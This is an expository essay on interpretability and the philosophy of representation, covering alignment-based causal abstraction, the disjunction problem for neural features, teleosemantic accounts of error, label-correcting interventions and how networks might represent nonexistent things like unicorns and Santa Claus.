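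Linear alignments gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training and approached 100% only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear alignment may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues also cite work by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who found that swapping a linear part of the activations can change the output by activating a parallel pathway, rather than through the feature the researcher meant to control. Others have disputed how serious this problem is.

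Even though an alignment is proven to exist for any algorithm, it can also be hard to learn in practice. In the equality network, the nonlinear alignment scored only about 50% for the causal model that stores the first object. It could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but not 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think their alignment was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof requires.

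### Testing alignments on new inputs

The language experiment first trained and tested the alignment on the same names in different sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on new names, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still reached 100% with a nonlinear alignment and did reasonably well with a linear one. This is the best available evidence that swaps can show whether the network has learned an algorithm or the alignment has memorised one, although it comes from one task and a small model.

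Geiger, Harding and Icard also appeal to generalisation. They accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, because anyone who had the alignment could in principle use it to control the network. But they deny that every algorithm implemented in this sense explains the network's behaviour. They describe a circuit that computes the answer to the equality task from all four inputs in a single step, and also records whether the first pair matches, though this record affects nothing. A suitable translation still turns the circuit into the model with L and R, since the answer and L together determine R. But because changing the record does nothing, a researcher who wants to change L under this translation has to rewrite the rule that computes the answer.

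They think a good explanation also predicts what happens with new inputs. A child who has learned to compare faces by computing L and R should be able to compare arrows the same way, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, R represented at most sameness within a limited range. They cite a study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear alignments helped predict how language models would do on variants of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

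*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an invertible recoding always preserves the causal relations of the network as a whole, but this doesn't give each concept its own block of coordinates. For that, an alignment must establish that each concept's value can be computed from its block and that interventions on the block correspond to interventions on the concept.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues more generally that evidence can only narrow the possible explanations to a set that the interventions tried so far can't tell apart, which applies to the dilemma here. The paper gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, the trained and untrained language models could be told apart by swaps with new names but not by swaps with familiar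 ones. A claim about a feature's causal role should therefore state which alignments the researcher allowed and which inputs they tried, just as a claim based on a probe should state the family of decoders.

### Meanings assumed at the inputs and outputs

A feature gets content from an alignment only if the inputs and outputs already have content, even when the alignment is perfect and generalises to every new input. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs have content, and set aside the question of how they got it.

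The equality task shows why this assumption matters. Suppose that each input is 1 for a smiling face and 0 for a frowning one, and that R is 1 when the third and fourth inputs are equal. R = 1 then means "same expression". If we reverse the code for the second face in each pair, so that 1 stands for frowning, equal inputs come from different expressions and R = 1 means "different expressions". The meaning of L reverses too, so L and R still agree exactly when both pairs have matching expressions or neither does, and the network's answers are still correct. The content of R has reversed, although the weights and the outcome of every possible swap are unchanged.

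Interchange interventions can therefore show what an internal feature represents only if the inputs and outputs already have meanings. This may be enough in practice for an image classifier, because people decided that one of its outputs means "horse" and can see whether a photograph shows one. A language model receives only tokens, so swaps could at best show that a feature plays the role in its processing that the word "horse" should play. They wouldn't show that the word, as the model uses it, refers to horses, unless a state's meaning is nothing more than its role in processing. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't commit to that view.

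## Telling an error from a broader concept

Even when a network's inputs and outputs have agreed meanings, it can be unclear whether a feature is making mistakes or represents something broader than its label. The horse feature fires on 90 of the 100 horses and on 45 other photographs. Suppose those 45 are the collection's only photographs of cows at night. We could say that the feature represents horses and makes 45 false alarms, or that it represents "horse or cow at night" and makes none.

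Mutual information favours the broader concept, which is present in 145 photographs:

H(Z) = 0.145 × log₂(1/0.145) + 0.855 × log₂(1/0.855) = 0.404 + 0.193 = 0.597 bits

When the feature fires, this concept is always present, so no uncertainty remains. When it is silent, the 10 missed horses leave 0.091 bits, as before:

I(Z;F) = 0.597 − 0.865 × 0.091 = 0.518 bits

| | Horse | Horse or cow at night |
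| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information, bits | 0.266 | 0.518 |
| Share of the concept's entropy | 57% | 87% |
| Precision | 67% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 93% |

A researcher who picks the best-scoring concept will therefore pick the disjunction, and the false alarms will count as correct. If the 10 missed horses are all lying down, the researcher can narrow the concept to "standing horse or cow at night", which matches the feature perfectly. Every feature has some concept that fits it exactly, so a researcher who always maximises information will never count anything a feature does as an error.

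Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. John Wentworth and Steve Petersen raised it for interpretability researchers in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, published in April 2025. They imagine a network with an activation vector for horses that sometimes activates when there is no horse. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if a horse is present would reject this one, even though it represents horses. The vector might look polysemantic when the network is actually making occasional errors.

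Comparing networks doesn't help much in telling an error from a broader concept. The claim that large models converge on a shared picture of reality rests on evidence that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that such evidence can't distinguish correct representation from error. Two networks that both place cows at night close to horses would agree with each other, whatever their features represent.

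### Learning periods and normal conditions

Dretske's solution was that a feature represents whatever it learned to indicate during a learning period. If it learned to indicate horses and a cow later activates it, that activation is an error. Fodor's objection that learning has no clear end is weaker for a network, because its weights stop changing when training stops (though training may resume later).

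Another of Fodor's objections is harder to answer. If the last training photograph had shown a cow at night, the feature would have fired on it too, so one could say that the network had learned "horse or cow at night" rather than "horse". Ruling this out by appealing to what the teacher meant to teach would assume the kind of content that Dretske wanted to explain. Interpretability researchers may not mind this, since they can look up the training labels. But a language model learns mostly by predicting text, and nobody labels the passages that are about horses.

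The philosopher Jesse Prinz combined a similar idea with a requirement of reliable causation. He held that a concept refers to the kind of thing that first caused it, provided that such things would also cause it in slightly different circumstances. Artiga (2014), in *Prinz's Naturalistic Theory of Intentional Content*, objects that the first monarch butterfly someone sees is also a butterfly and an insect, so the theory doesn't determine which of these the concept refers to. Likewise, the first horse in the training data was also a "horse or cow at night". Artiga considers a repair that examines cases where only one of the two candidates applies. In our example, those cases are cows at night. The feature fires on them, so the repair selects the broader concept.

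Another approach counts only the feature's responses under normal conditions, such as good light. If the 45 cows are the only subjects photographed at night, removing them leaves 955 photographs. The feature now has no false alarms, and its information about horses rises to 0.401 bits, or 83% of the entropy. However, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" apply to exactly the same remaining photographs, so they have the same score. The excluded photographs were the evidence for the broader concept, and the remaining ones give no reason to prefer "horse".

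Fodor raised two further problems. The feature might mean "horse in good light", which would not cover horses seen at night. And even if it means "horse" in daylight, we need a reason to think it still means "horse" at night rather than "horse or cow".

We could also exclude disjunctions from the list of candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Robert Rupert's proposal that a term for a natural kind refers to whichever natural kind sets it off most reliably. Suppose the collection also contains 100 cows in daylight, none of which sets off the feature. Horses then set it off 90% of the time and cows 31% of the time, so under this proposal the feature means "horse". Cows at night set it off every time, but they are not a natural kind. Researchers who match features against a fixed list of concepts do something similar, usually without arguing for it. The restriction gives the intuitive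 answer here, but Rupert's version covers only natural kinds, and a feature could presumably represent something else.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was to ask which causes depend on which. Presumably, cows at night set off the feature only because horses do. If horses didn't set it off, cows at night wouldn't either, but horses would still set it off even if cows at night didn't. On this theory, the feature means "horse" because of this one-way dependence.

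The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise, a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell would be a counterexample. The bell makes the dog salivate only because of an earlier link with food, yet salivation doesn't mean "food".

Researchers could try to test this by retraining a network until the feature ignores cows at night, then checking whether it still responds to horses. They could also do the reverse, removing the response to horses and checking the response to cows at night. The results might depend on how they remove each response, though. Suppose the feature responds to a large, four-legged outline. Making it ignore the outline would stop it responding to both horses and cows, which would suggest that both responses depend on the outline and neither depends on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar problem for perception, since dogs affect the brain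 only through patterns of light, sound and so on.

Artificial triggers are another difficulty for Fodor's theory. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that a microelectrode could activate a brain state whether or not dogs ever activate it. Interpretability researchers routinely set features to chosen values, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Activating the horse feature this way doesn't depend on horses, so on a strict reading of the theory, any feature that researchers can control directly would have no content. We could exclude such interventions, but we would need a reason that didn't already assume what the feature means.

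### What training selected the feature for

Wentworth and Petersen mainly discuss *teleosemantics*, the view that a state's content depends on its function. A heart's function is to pump blood, and its thumping noise is a by-product, because only the pumping helps to explain why animals with hearts survived. A heart that stops still has that function, but fails to perform it. In the same way, training may have optimised a feature to fire when horses are present, and firing when there is no horse would then be a malfunction. Researchers would have to study what training selected the feature for, as well as what it now does. Wentworth isn't convinced that this is the right solution, but thinks it at least addresses the problem.

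Whether the feature's response to cows at night is an error depends on the training data. If the data included many correctly labelled cows at night, firing on them usually increased the loss. In that case, training pushed against the response without eliminating it, so it is an error.

If the training data contained no cows at night, training never penalised the feature's response to them. One comment on the dialogue makes this objection in evolutionary terms, suggesting that perhaps none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night. But training didn't reward the response either. Only the feature's response to horses helps explain why training produced the feature, so a defender of teleosemantics can treat the response to cows as a by-product, like the noise a heart makes. Under some versions of teleosemantics, the response still wouldn't count as a misrepresentation. Harding notes that these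 versions usually require something to go wrong inside the system, and here the network works as training left it, in an environment that has changed.

It is also hard to say what training selected for. If every horse in the training data had a certain outline, responding to the outline reduced the loss just as much as responding to horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with rabbits that freeze when they see dogs or things that merely look like dogs. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a reply to this kind of objection. Dogs explain why freezing helped, because they eat rabbits and the look-alikes don't. For an image classifier, the closest equivalent to being eaten is getting the label wrong. Applied strictly, their reasoning might imply that the feature represents "photograph that annotators call a horse", so that it would be correct to fire on cows at night if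 annotators had labelled them all as horses.

Training also shapes a feature only through its effect on the whole network's output. Suppose the horse feature fires on cows at night, but a second feature also fires on them and lowers the "horse" score by the same amount. The output is then correct, so training does little to remove the horse feature's false alarms, however many there are. According to another comment, networks may not need tidy features at all, since they could recognise objects perfectly using features such as "horse or night cow or submarine", if they had enough of them.

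One suggested alternative defines function by future selection, so the response to cows is an error if later learning would remove it, for instance after someone points out the animal's horns. This works for a person who keeps learning, but many networks have fixed weights once in use, and it would be strange if their features then had no content.

Teleosemantics also makes content depend on history. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance. The classical version of teleosemantics implies that Swampman's brain states represent nothing, because they have no history of selection. Nicholas Shea agrees that they represent nothing at first, but holds that they can acquire content through learning and feedback. His view leaves room for content in trained networks, which learn but do not evolve biologically. However, two networks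 with identical weights could have features with different contents if they had learned from different labels, and no experiment on the finished networks could reveal the difference.

### Errors as failed predictions

One commenter on the dialogue rejects the appeal to function and looks at what the observer expects to see next. Someone who sees a cow at night and is confident that a torch will reveal a horse is straightforwardly wrong. But if they think the torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what they have in mind.

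Suppose that a later part of the network receives only the information that the horse feature has fired, and has to predict whether a brighter photograph of the same scene would show a horse. The correct probability is two thirds, which gives an average surprise of 0.918 bits. If the network instead assigns 99% to a horse, its average surprise is about 2.22 bits, because the surprise is 6.64 bits whenever the photograph shows a cow. The extra 1.3 bits come from treating a mixed signal as a reliable sign of horses.

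A hedged prediction could mean that the feature represents the disjunction, or that the network treats the feature as an unreliable sign of horses. We could tell which by looking at where the remaining third of the probability goes. It should go to cows if the feature means "horse or cow at night", and be spread over many things if the feature means "probably a horse".

This account suits networks that generate images or text, because their outputs reflect their expectations. Wentworth and Petersen consider a network that removes noise from images and turns a picture of a cow at night into one of a horse. This would be strong evidence that it was treating the cow as a horse. The account works less well for statements. As Petersen points out, a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words very well, in which case it has made no mistake by this standard.

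The label "horse or cow at night" predicts when the feature will fire, but "horse" may better predict what the network does afterwards. Mutual information between the feature and the input measures only how well a label predicts firing, so it is biased towards the disjunction.

### Correcting the label

Harding proposes to test for misrepresentation by changing the label on which the rest of the network acts. Let h be the activations on one input, a(h) the edited activations, and q the label probabilities that the researcher wants the network to act on. A *modify* intervention must bring the prediction of every successful and plausible probe g closer to q:

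KL(q ‖ g(a(h))) < KL(q ‖ g(h))

The intervention must also leave probes for other properties approximately unchanged, which is the control condition. A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention whose target is the true label. The activations misrepresent the property if a correct intervention improves the network's output in the expected way.

Suppose a probe assigns a 90% probability that a photograph of a cow at night shows a horse. The true label is "no horse", so the divergence is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. Editing the activations to lower the probability to 20% reduces the divergence to log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. If the output of every other plausible probe also moves towards the true label, other properties stay the same, and the classifier stops labelling the photograph "horse", the original activations misrepresented the cow as a horse. For the sentence about dancing waltzes,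 the researcher would change the label of "waltzes" from verb to noun, and BERT should become more likely to judge the sentence grammatical.

The task determines what counts as an error. If a classifier has to find horses, correcting the label for a photograph of a cow at night helps. If another classifier uses the same feature to find large farm animals, the same edit could make its output worse. If the researcher tests for "horse or cow at night", the photograph already has the right label, so there is nothing to correct. The test can show that activations are wrong about a given concept in a given task, but the researcher still has to choose the concept. Harding accepts that the criteria offer little guidance on how to make content determinate.

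Swapping in activations from another input is a limited substitute, because the researcher needs a second input that differs only in the relevant property and must assume that the network represents that input correctly. Harding also points out that "if the network had represented this input correctly" may not mean the same as "if it had represented this input as it did another".

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, came close to a correct intervention with an LSTM language model. They used sentences in which a noun of the opposite number separates the subject from the verb, as in "the key to the cabinets is". Probes on one part of the network's second layer identified the verb's number with 91% accuracy in sentences the model got right, but only 65% in those it got wrong. In the sentences the model got wrong, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after the intervening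 noun. The researchers conclude that the information had gone, but accuracy could also fall below chance if the activations carried the wrong number. They then used probes to push the activations towards the right number just after the subject, and the model's accuracy increased greatly.

This is good evidence that the model's errors came partly from its internal states. But the correct number is also the answer to the task, so the edit might have helped just as much if the model had no information about number. The probe's prediction before the edit can help separate these cases. A prediction near 50–50 suggests that the information was missing, while a confident wrong prediction suggests that the model misrepresented the number.

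In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) developed a general way to correct concepts in ordinary networks. They train a probe on a small labelled dataset, then search for activations that give the desired concept labels while staying close to the originals. They call the average fall in the network's loss after correction its *intervenability*. In their illustration, a network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and correcting concepts such as "timid" and "fierce" changes its answer to "grizzly bear". Staying close to the original activations is a rough way of meeting Harding's control condition. Training networks to respond better to these corrections made them much more effective, but the results are weak evidence about the original network because the extra training encourages reliance on the concepts.

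Errors are easier to identify in a *concept bottleneck model*, which makes its predictions through units that stand for named concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), a unit for "a hat" fired on a photograph of a strainer, and the model predicted "poke bonnet", a type of hat. Setting that unit to zero changed the prediction to "strainer". *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted "barbershop" because its unit for a barbershop sign fired when there was no sign.

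The second paper also tested corrections on a large scale, by adjusting the units for concepts present in each image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The corrections fixed 41% of the original errors and changed fewer than 3% of the correct predictions. On a set of bird photographs, they fixed 61% of the errors but changed 10% of the correct predictions. As with the verbs, the labels may have supplied information that the model lacked. These units count as wrong because their designers specified what they should represent, which nobody does for the features of an ordinary network.

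### A mistake, several meanings or the wrong direction

Suppose a researcher finds a sparse autoencoder unit that fires on horses and also on cows at night. The network may be mistaking cows for horses, or it may use the feature for both animals. The autoencoder may also have introduced the error. A comment on the dialogue gives the example of a "cat" unit that also fires on raccoons. The autoencoder's training objective might have produced this unit even though the network's own cat detector never responds to raccoons.

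These explanations predict different results:

| Test | The network is mistaken | The feature has several meanings | The tool found the wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See how the network responds to a cow at night | As if to a horse | Appropriately for a cow | Often appropriately for a cow |
| Correct the label to "no horse" | Output improves | Output stays the same or gets worse | Little change, if the network doesn't use this direction |
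| Fit the tool again, or use another method | False alarms remain | Response to cows remains | Response to cows may disappear |
| Brighten the photograph | Feature should fall silent | Feature still fires, if one meaning is "cow" | No clear prediction |

No single test is enough. Brightening the photograph can't distinguish a mistake from a feature that means "horse or cow in the dark", because the feature would stop activating in either case. The researcher then has to rely on how the network uses the feature. More than one explanation can also be true, for example if the autoencoder adds false alarms to a detector that already makes some.

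A correct output doesn't prove that the feature was right. According to the same comment, later parts of the network may correct a detector's errors. The detector's false alarms would remain when the researcher used other methods, even though they could look like a fault in the tool. Switching off the correcting parts should make the output wrong.

A wrong output also doesn't prove that the feature was wrong. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examined a network that predicted word endings in Basque. Even when the network chose the wrong ending, probes of its activations could recover much of the information it needed. Baker and colleagues use the term *misuse* for a failure to use good information properly, and suggest that this is why people wearing image-flipping glasses reach to the wrong side. To find misuse, a researcher has to check whether the activations were already correct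 before trying to correct them.

Trying these tests on networks whose errors are known in advance would help. The same comment proposes training small networks under conditions that favor imperfect detectors, for example by giving them a noisy signal and penalizing some errors more than others. There appear to be no published results from such an experiment.

The design could also make the disjunction problem harder. Suppose that missing a horse is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy is then for the feature to fire whenever the probability of a horse is above 1/11, or about 9%, so most of its activations could be false alarms even if training had worked perfectly. We could say that the feature represents horses and is often wrong, or that it represents "at least a 9% chance of a horse" and is nearly always right. Even if the builders knew the signal, the noise and how bad each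 error is, they would still have to decide which description gives the feature's content.

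## Concepts of things that do not exist

The horse feature is hard to interpret, but at least horses are sometimes there. Unicorns never are. Let Z be 1 if a photograph shows a real unicorn and 0 otherwise. Z is 0 for every photograph ever taken, so its entropy is:

H(Z) = 1 × log₂(1/1) = 0 bits

No photograph contains a unicorn, so a variable Z that records whether a photograph contains one never changes, and its entropy H(Z) is zero. Mutual information can't be negative or exceed H(Z), so I(Z;F) is zero for every feature F in every network. Dividing by the entropy doesn't help, because 0/0 is undefined. If Z recorded horses instead, and every photograph in the collection happened to contain one, adding photographs without horses would solve the problem, but no added photograph can contain a unicorn. Unicorns also can't cause a feature to fire, so definitions of representation that require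 causation fail too.

People have concepts of unicorns, Santa Claus, and Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers proposed to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Language models can write about all three. The measure gives zero bits in each case, so it can't explain why a feature represents unicorns rather than Santa Claus.

Claims that are always false raise a similar problem. The Earth exists and causes many thoughts, but it is never flat, so the variable "the Earth is flat" is always 0. The variable "the Earth is round" is always 1, so both have zero entropy. A person's belief about the Earth's shape therefore has zero mutual information with its actual shape, whether they think it is flat or round.

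The philosopher Franz Brentano argued in 1874 that mental states, unlike physical ones, are about something, and that what they are about need not exist. People can think about unicorns, for example, although there are none. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, makes the same point about representation in general: a system can represent an object whether or not the object exists. Mutual information and causation, by contrast, hold only between things that exist.

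Pimentel and Cotterell's Bayesian measure can avoid the zero because it bases its predictions on an agent's beliefs. Suppose an astronomer gives Vulcan a 10% chance of existing. The astronomer's surprise on learning that Vulcan does not exist would be log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. If a feature fires and raises the astronomer's estimate to 50%, the surprise becomes 1 bit, so the feature has provided −0.85 bits, which measures how far it has misled the astronomer. A feature that lowered the estimate would get a positive score.

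A simpler defence is that information is sufficient for representation but not necessary. Yetman's conditions have this form, so unicorns aren't a counterexample, but the conditions also don't explain how anything represents a unicorn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this defence as ad hoc. Setting aside abstract objects might be justified, but unicorns would be ordinary physical animals if they existed.

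### Talk of Santa

The most obvious repair is to choose a variable that does vary. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 passages mention Santa, and that a feature in a language model fires on 190 of those and on 10 others. If Z is now "the passage mentions Santa", then:

H(Z) = 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98) = 0.141 bits

When the feature fires, 95% of the passages mention Santa, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty. When it is silent, about 0.1% do, which leaves 0.012 bits:

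H(Z|F) = 0.02 × 0.286 + 0.98 × 0.012 = 0.017 bits

I(Z;F) = 0.141 − 0.017 = 0.124 bits

The feature removes 88% of the uncertainty, compared with 57% for the horse feature. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Petersen assumes that researchers could find such a feature and use it to make a model bring up Santa as persistently as the altered Claude 3 Sonnet brought up the Golden Gate Bridge.

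The calculation measures information about passages that discuss Santa Claus, not about Santa himself, and a more precise label wouldn't change that. Researchers can refine the label by reading the 10 other passages. If those are about Santa Barbara, the feature may be responding to the word. If they describe a man with a sack coming down a chimney, it is more likely responding to the topic.

A language model that receives only text is in much the same position with horses as with Santa, since its input contains the word "horse" but never a horse. Real horses, unlike Santa, helped to cause what people wrote about them, but a table of counts doesn't record this difference.

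Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent text, not the world. If a model completes "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. One reason is that many tokens are fragments, like the "und", "es" and "ired" of "undesired", which don't stand for anything in the world. Another is that the models learn from texts instead of direct data about the world. Their makers also call them models of language. More exactly, Ruyant holds that each model represents a class of *appropriate* text, because developers filter the training data and then train the model to give the kind of answers they want.

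On this view, Santa is no harder for a language model to represent than Venus, but only because the model doesn't directly represent Venus either. People, too, learn about Venus mostly from what others say and write. Ruyant's reasons also apply better to whole models than to their features. Ruyant asks what users can properly take a model to stand for. A map of Lisbon, for example, stands for Lisbon even if someone uses it in Brussels. That doesn't settle what an internal feature carries information about.

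One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives a similar answer for human beliefs. Someone who thinks that Santa is green and furry and hates fun will make bad predictions about what other people say. Beliefs about Santa therefore share information with the cultural idea of Santa, and the commenter concludes that they are about that idea. This explains why some claims about Santa are better than others. But the cultural idea exists, so if a child's belief that Santa exists were about that idea, the belief would be true and an adult who denied it would be wrong.

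Replacing the variable can also leave behaviour unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Angela Mendelovici in which someone represents objects as *intrinsically heavy*. Nothing has this property, since weight depends on gravity. The person's state carries zero bits about intrinsic heaviness but perhaps a lot about being heavy on Earth, so a researcher who maximised information would choose "heavy on Earth" as the label. But the person expects an anvil to be just as hard to lift on the Moon, which makes sense only if the state means "intrinsically heavy".

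### Believers and non-believers

A child who believes in Santa and an adult who doesn't may both think of Santa when they hear the same 200 passages, 190 that mention Santa and 10 that don't. If the brain states for Santa fire on exactly the same passages in both people, their tables of counts are identical. Each state then carries 0.124 bits of information about whether a passage mentions Santa, so the measure doesn't distinguish a believer from a non-believer.

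The same commenter suggests that beliefs are really about future observations. Wentworth calls it much closer to his own view, and he and Petersen sometimes argue about it. This view does distinguish the child from the adult. Suppose they wait by the fireplace on Christmas Eve. The child is 90% sure that a man in red will appear, and the adult is 99% sure that a parent will. A parent appears. If the child gave the remaining 10% to a parent, the child's surprise is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, while the adult's is about 0.01 bits. The true outcome never varies, so mutual information with it is zero for both, even though their surprise differs greatly.

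This works less well for concepts that nobody applies to the real world. An adult who doesn't believe in unicorns expects to see them only in pictures and stories, which brings back the problem of talk. The adult also has conditional expectations, for example that a unicorn would have one horn if it walked into the room. But the condition never holds, so these expectations can't be scored against real observations.

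Researchers have looked for signs of belief in language models that are separate from what the models say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, then had models play historical figures. The statements included falsehoods that each figure would have accepted. For Darwin, one of these was about the luminiferous aether, a nonexistent substance once thought to carry light waves.

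On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05, although the model played the characters convincingly. When the researchers had the model assert one of the falsehoods and then challenged the claim, the model defended it 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on the character's worldview and self-descriptions, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended its claims 62% of the time.

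A model can therefore talk like a believer while its truth scores hardly change, much like an adult telling a child about Santa. The probes' labels recorded whether each statement is true today, and a second set of labels recorded whether the character would have accepted it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might respond to a statement's coherence or likelihood rather than to belief. Even a perfect truth probe would show only whether the model treats a statement about the aether as true, not what makes the statement about the aether.

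### A horse with a horn

Another repair is to build the concept from representations of things that exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thought about a unicorn, made up of representations of a horse, a horn and the relation between them. Horses and horns are sometimes present and sometimes absent, so features can carry information about each. Vulcan could likewise be represented as "the planet inside Mercury's orbit", since planets and Mercury's orbit both exist.

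The repair works only if the network stores the parts separately. Suppose instead that an image classifier has a single unit that fires only when it detects both a horse's body and a horn on its forehead. If the unit works perfectly, it never fires on photographs of real animals. Its entropy is then zero, so it carries no information about horses or horns either.

A phrase made of familiar words can also have a meaning that its parts don't supply. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) studies how Phi-2, a small language model, distinguishes "hot dog" from "cold dog". The difference between the activations for the two phrases had components for being edible, for not being a pet and for temperature. The paper added these components to the "cold dog" activations at one layer and measured how much of the probability that the model gave to food and animal words went to food words. The edible component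 alone raised this share from 0 to 3%, and the not-a-pet component alone raised it to 1%. Together they raised it to 98%. The temperature component had no effect.

In Phi-2, the food meaning of "hot dog" is not a combination of "hot" and "dog", though the experiment covered only one pair of prompts in one model. "Unicorn" may be a combination of simpler concepts, but researchers would have to look for those concepts inside the network instead of taking them from a dictionary definition.

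A description can also fit something the concept isn't about. One commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* imagines a novelist whose invented murder happens to match a real one. The novel isn't about the real murder. Similarly, if an animal on a distant planet looked like a horse with a horn, old stories about unicorns wouldn't turn out to be about that animal. But the description still matters. The commenter points out that a child who says Santa lives in deserts, has a venomous stinger and is related to spiders is describing a scorpion and has got the name wrong.

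### Laws that nothing satisfies

A law can hold even if nothing satisfies its condition. For example, there might be a law that unicorns would activate a certain feature, even though unicorns do not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this gives theories based on laws an advantage over theories based on causal relations between individual things.

For an image classifier, researchers could try to test such a law with computer-generated pictures. Suppose half of the test pictures show generated unicorns and half show real horses. If the feature fires on 95% of the unicorns and 1% of the horses, it carries about 0.82 bits of information about whether a picture shows a unicorn or a horse. But "picture of a unicorn" is again a substitute variable, and whoever made the pictures had to decide what a unicorn looks like. The feature might respond just as strongly to a horse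 wearing a false horn. That would bring back the disjunction problem, and researchers have no real unicorns to compare with the horse.

The law is even less direct for a language model. If unicorns existed, people would have written different books about them, and training on those books would have produced a different network, so the law would concern a feature in that other network.

The encyclopedia also points out that the repair fails for individuals, because laws connect properties. There could be a law about planets, but not one about Vulcan in particular. The same problem arises for Santa, who is supposed to be one particular person.

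Things that couldn't exist are harder still. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied sentences about chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (inconceivable). Fire might chill drinks if the laws of physics were different, but it isn't clear what chilling a drink with yesterday would be, so no law could specify how a feature would respond to it.

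Language models nevertheless distinguish the categories. Lepori and colleagues averaged the differences in activations between paired sentences to find a direction for each pair of categories, then used it to classify sentences from other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions worked at least as well as the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. The probabilities alone can fail to separate possible sentences from impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared pairs of sentences, such as one in which a delinquent gives a car a parking ticket and an impossible one in which a stamp does. In some conditions, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time.

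The experiments on activations avoid zero entropy because the category label varies from sentence to sentence, even though impossible events never happen. Experts labeled each sentence by the kind of event it describes, not by whether the people and things in it exist, so a sentence about an invented person putting ice in a drink would still be labeled probable.

### Mistaken inferences from what people say

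The last repair treats Santa as an error in an otherwise reliable way of learning. According to another commenter on the dialogue, children learn to infer what exists from what adults tell them because the two usually match. Adults would say similar things whether Santa existed or they were all trying to fool the child, so the child can't tell the two cases apart and settles on the simpler explanation.

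The commenter adds that the two cases aren't alike, because adults would presumably be more frightened if a magical being did visit children at night. The cases look alike only to someone with a very incomplete idea of how adults behave. Such errors can also build on each other. Ghost hunters may read their instruments correctly and still wrongly infer a ghost, because they earlier mistook "many people think these instruments work" for "these instruments work".

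Some things exist and others do not, so we can measure how much information a state carries about existence. Suppose a child hears about 1,000 kinds of things and people, of which 900 exist. Adults vouch for 890 of the real ones and for 10 of the others, including Santa. If the child has a state that marks something as real whenever adults vouch for it, that state wrongly marks Santa and nine others as real, and it carries 0.343 bits about existence, or 73% of the maximum.

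This is a better explanation of how the child comes to believe in Santa than of the child's concept of Santa. The "real" state responds in the same way to Santa and the tooth fairy, so it can't be what makes the child's thought about one rather than the other. Teleosemantics has a similar difficulty, because neither training nor evolution could have selected a state for detecting Santa when there was no Santa to detect.

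### Invented names and familiar fictions

Several experiments have looked for features that carry this more general kind of information. Most of these features measure how familiar a model is with a name, even though their labels sound like "real" and "not real".

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got them all wrong. They found sparse autoencoder units that fired almost exclusively on one group or the other, across all four types of entity. When they amplified an "unknown" unit in the chat version of the smaller model, the model refused nearly every question about unknown entities. Amplifying a "known" unit could make the model invent facts about a player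 who didn't exist.

The unknown entities in the main dataset came from Wikidata, so they generally existed. The "unknown" units also fired more often on the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. Santa Claus, who does not exist, would presumably count as known. These units therefore seem to carry information about what the model can recall rather than what exists, and that information is useful for predicting invented answers.

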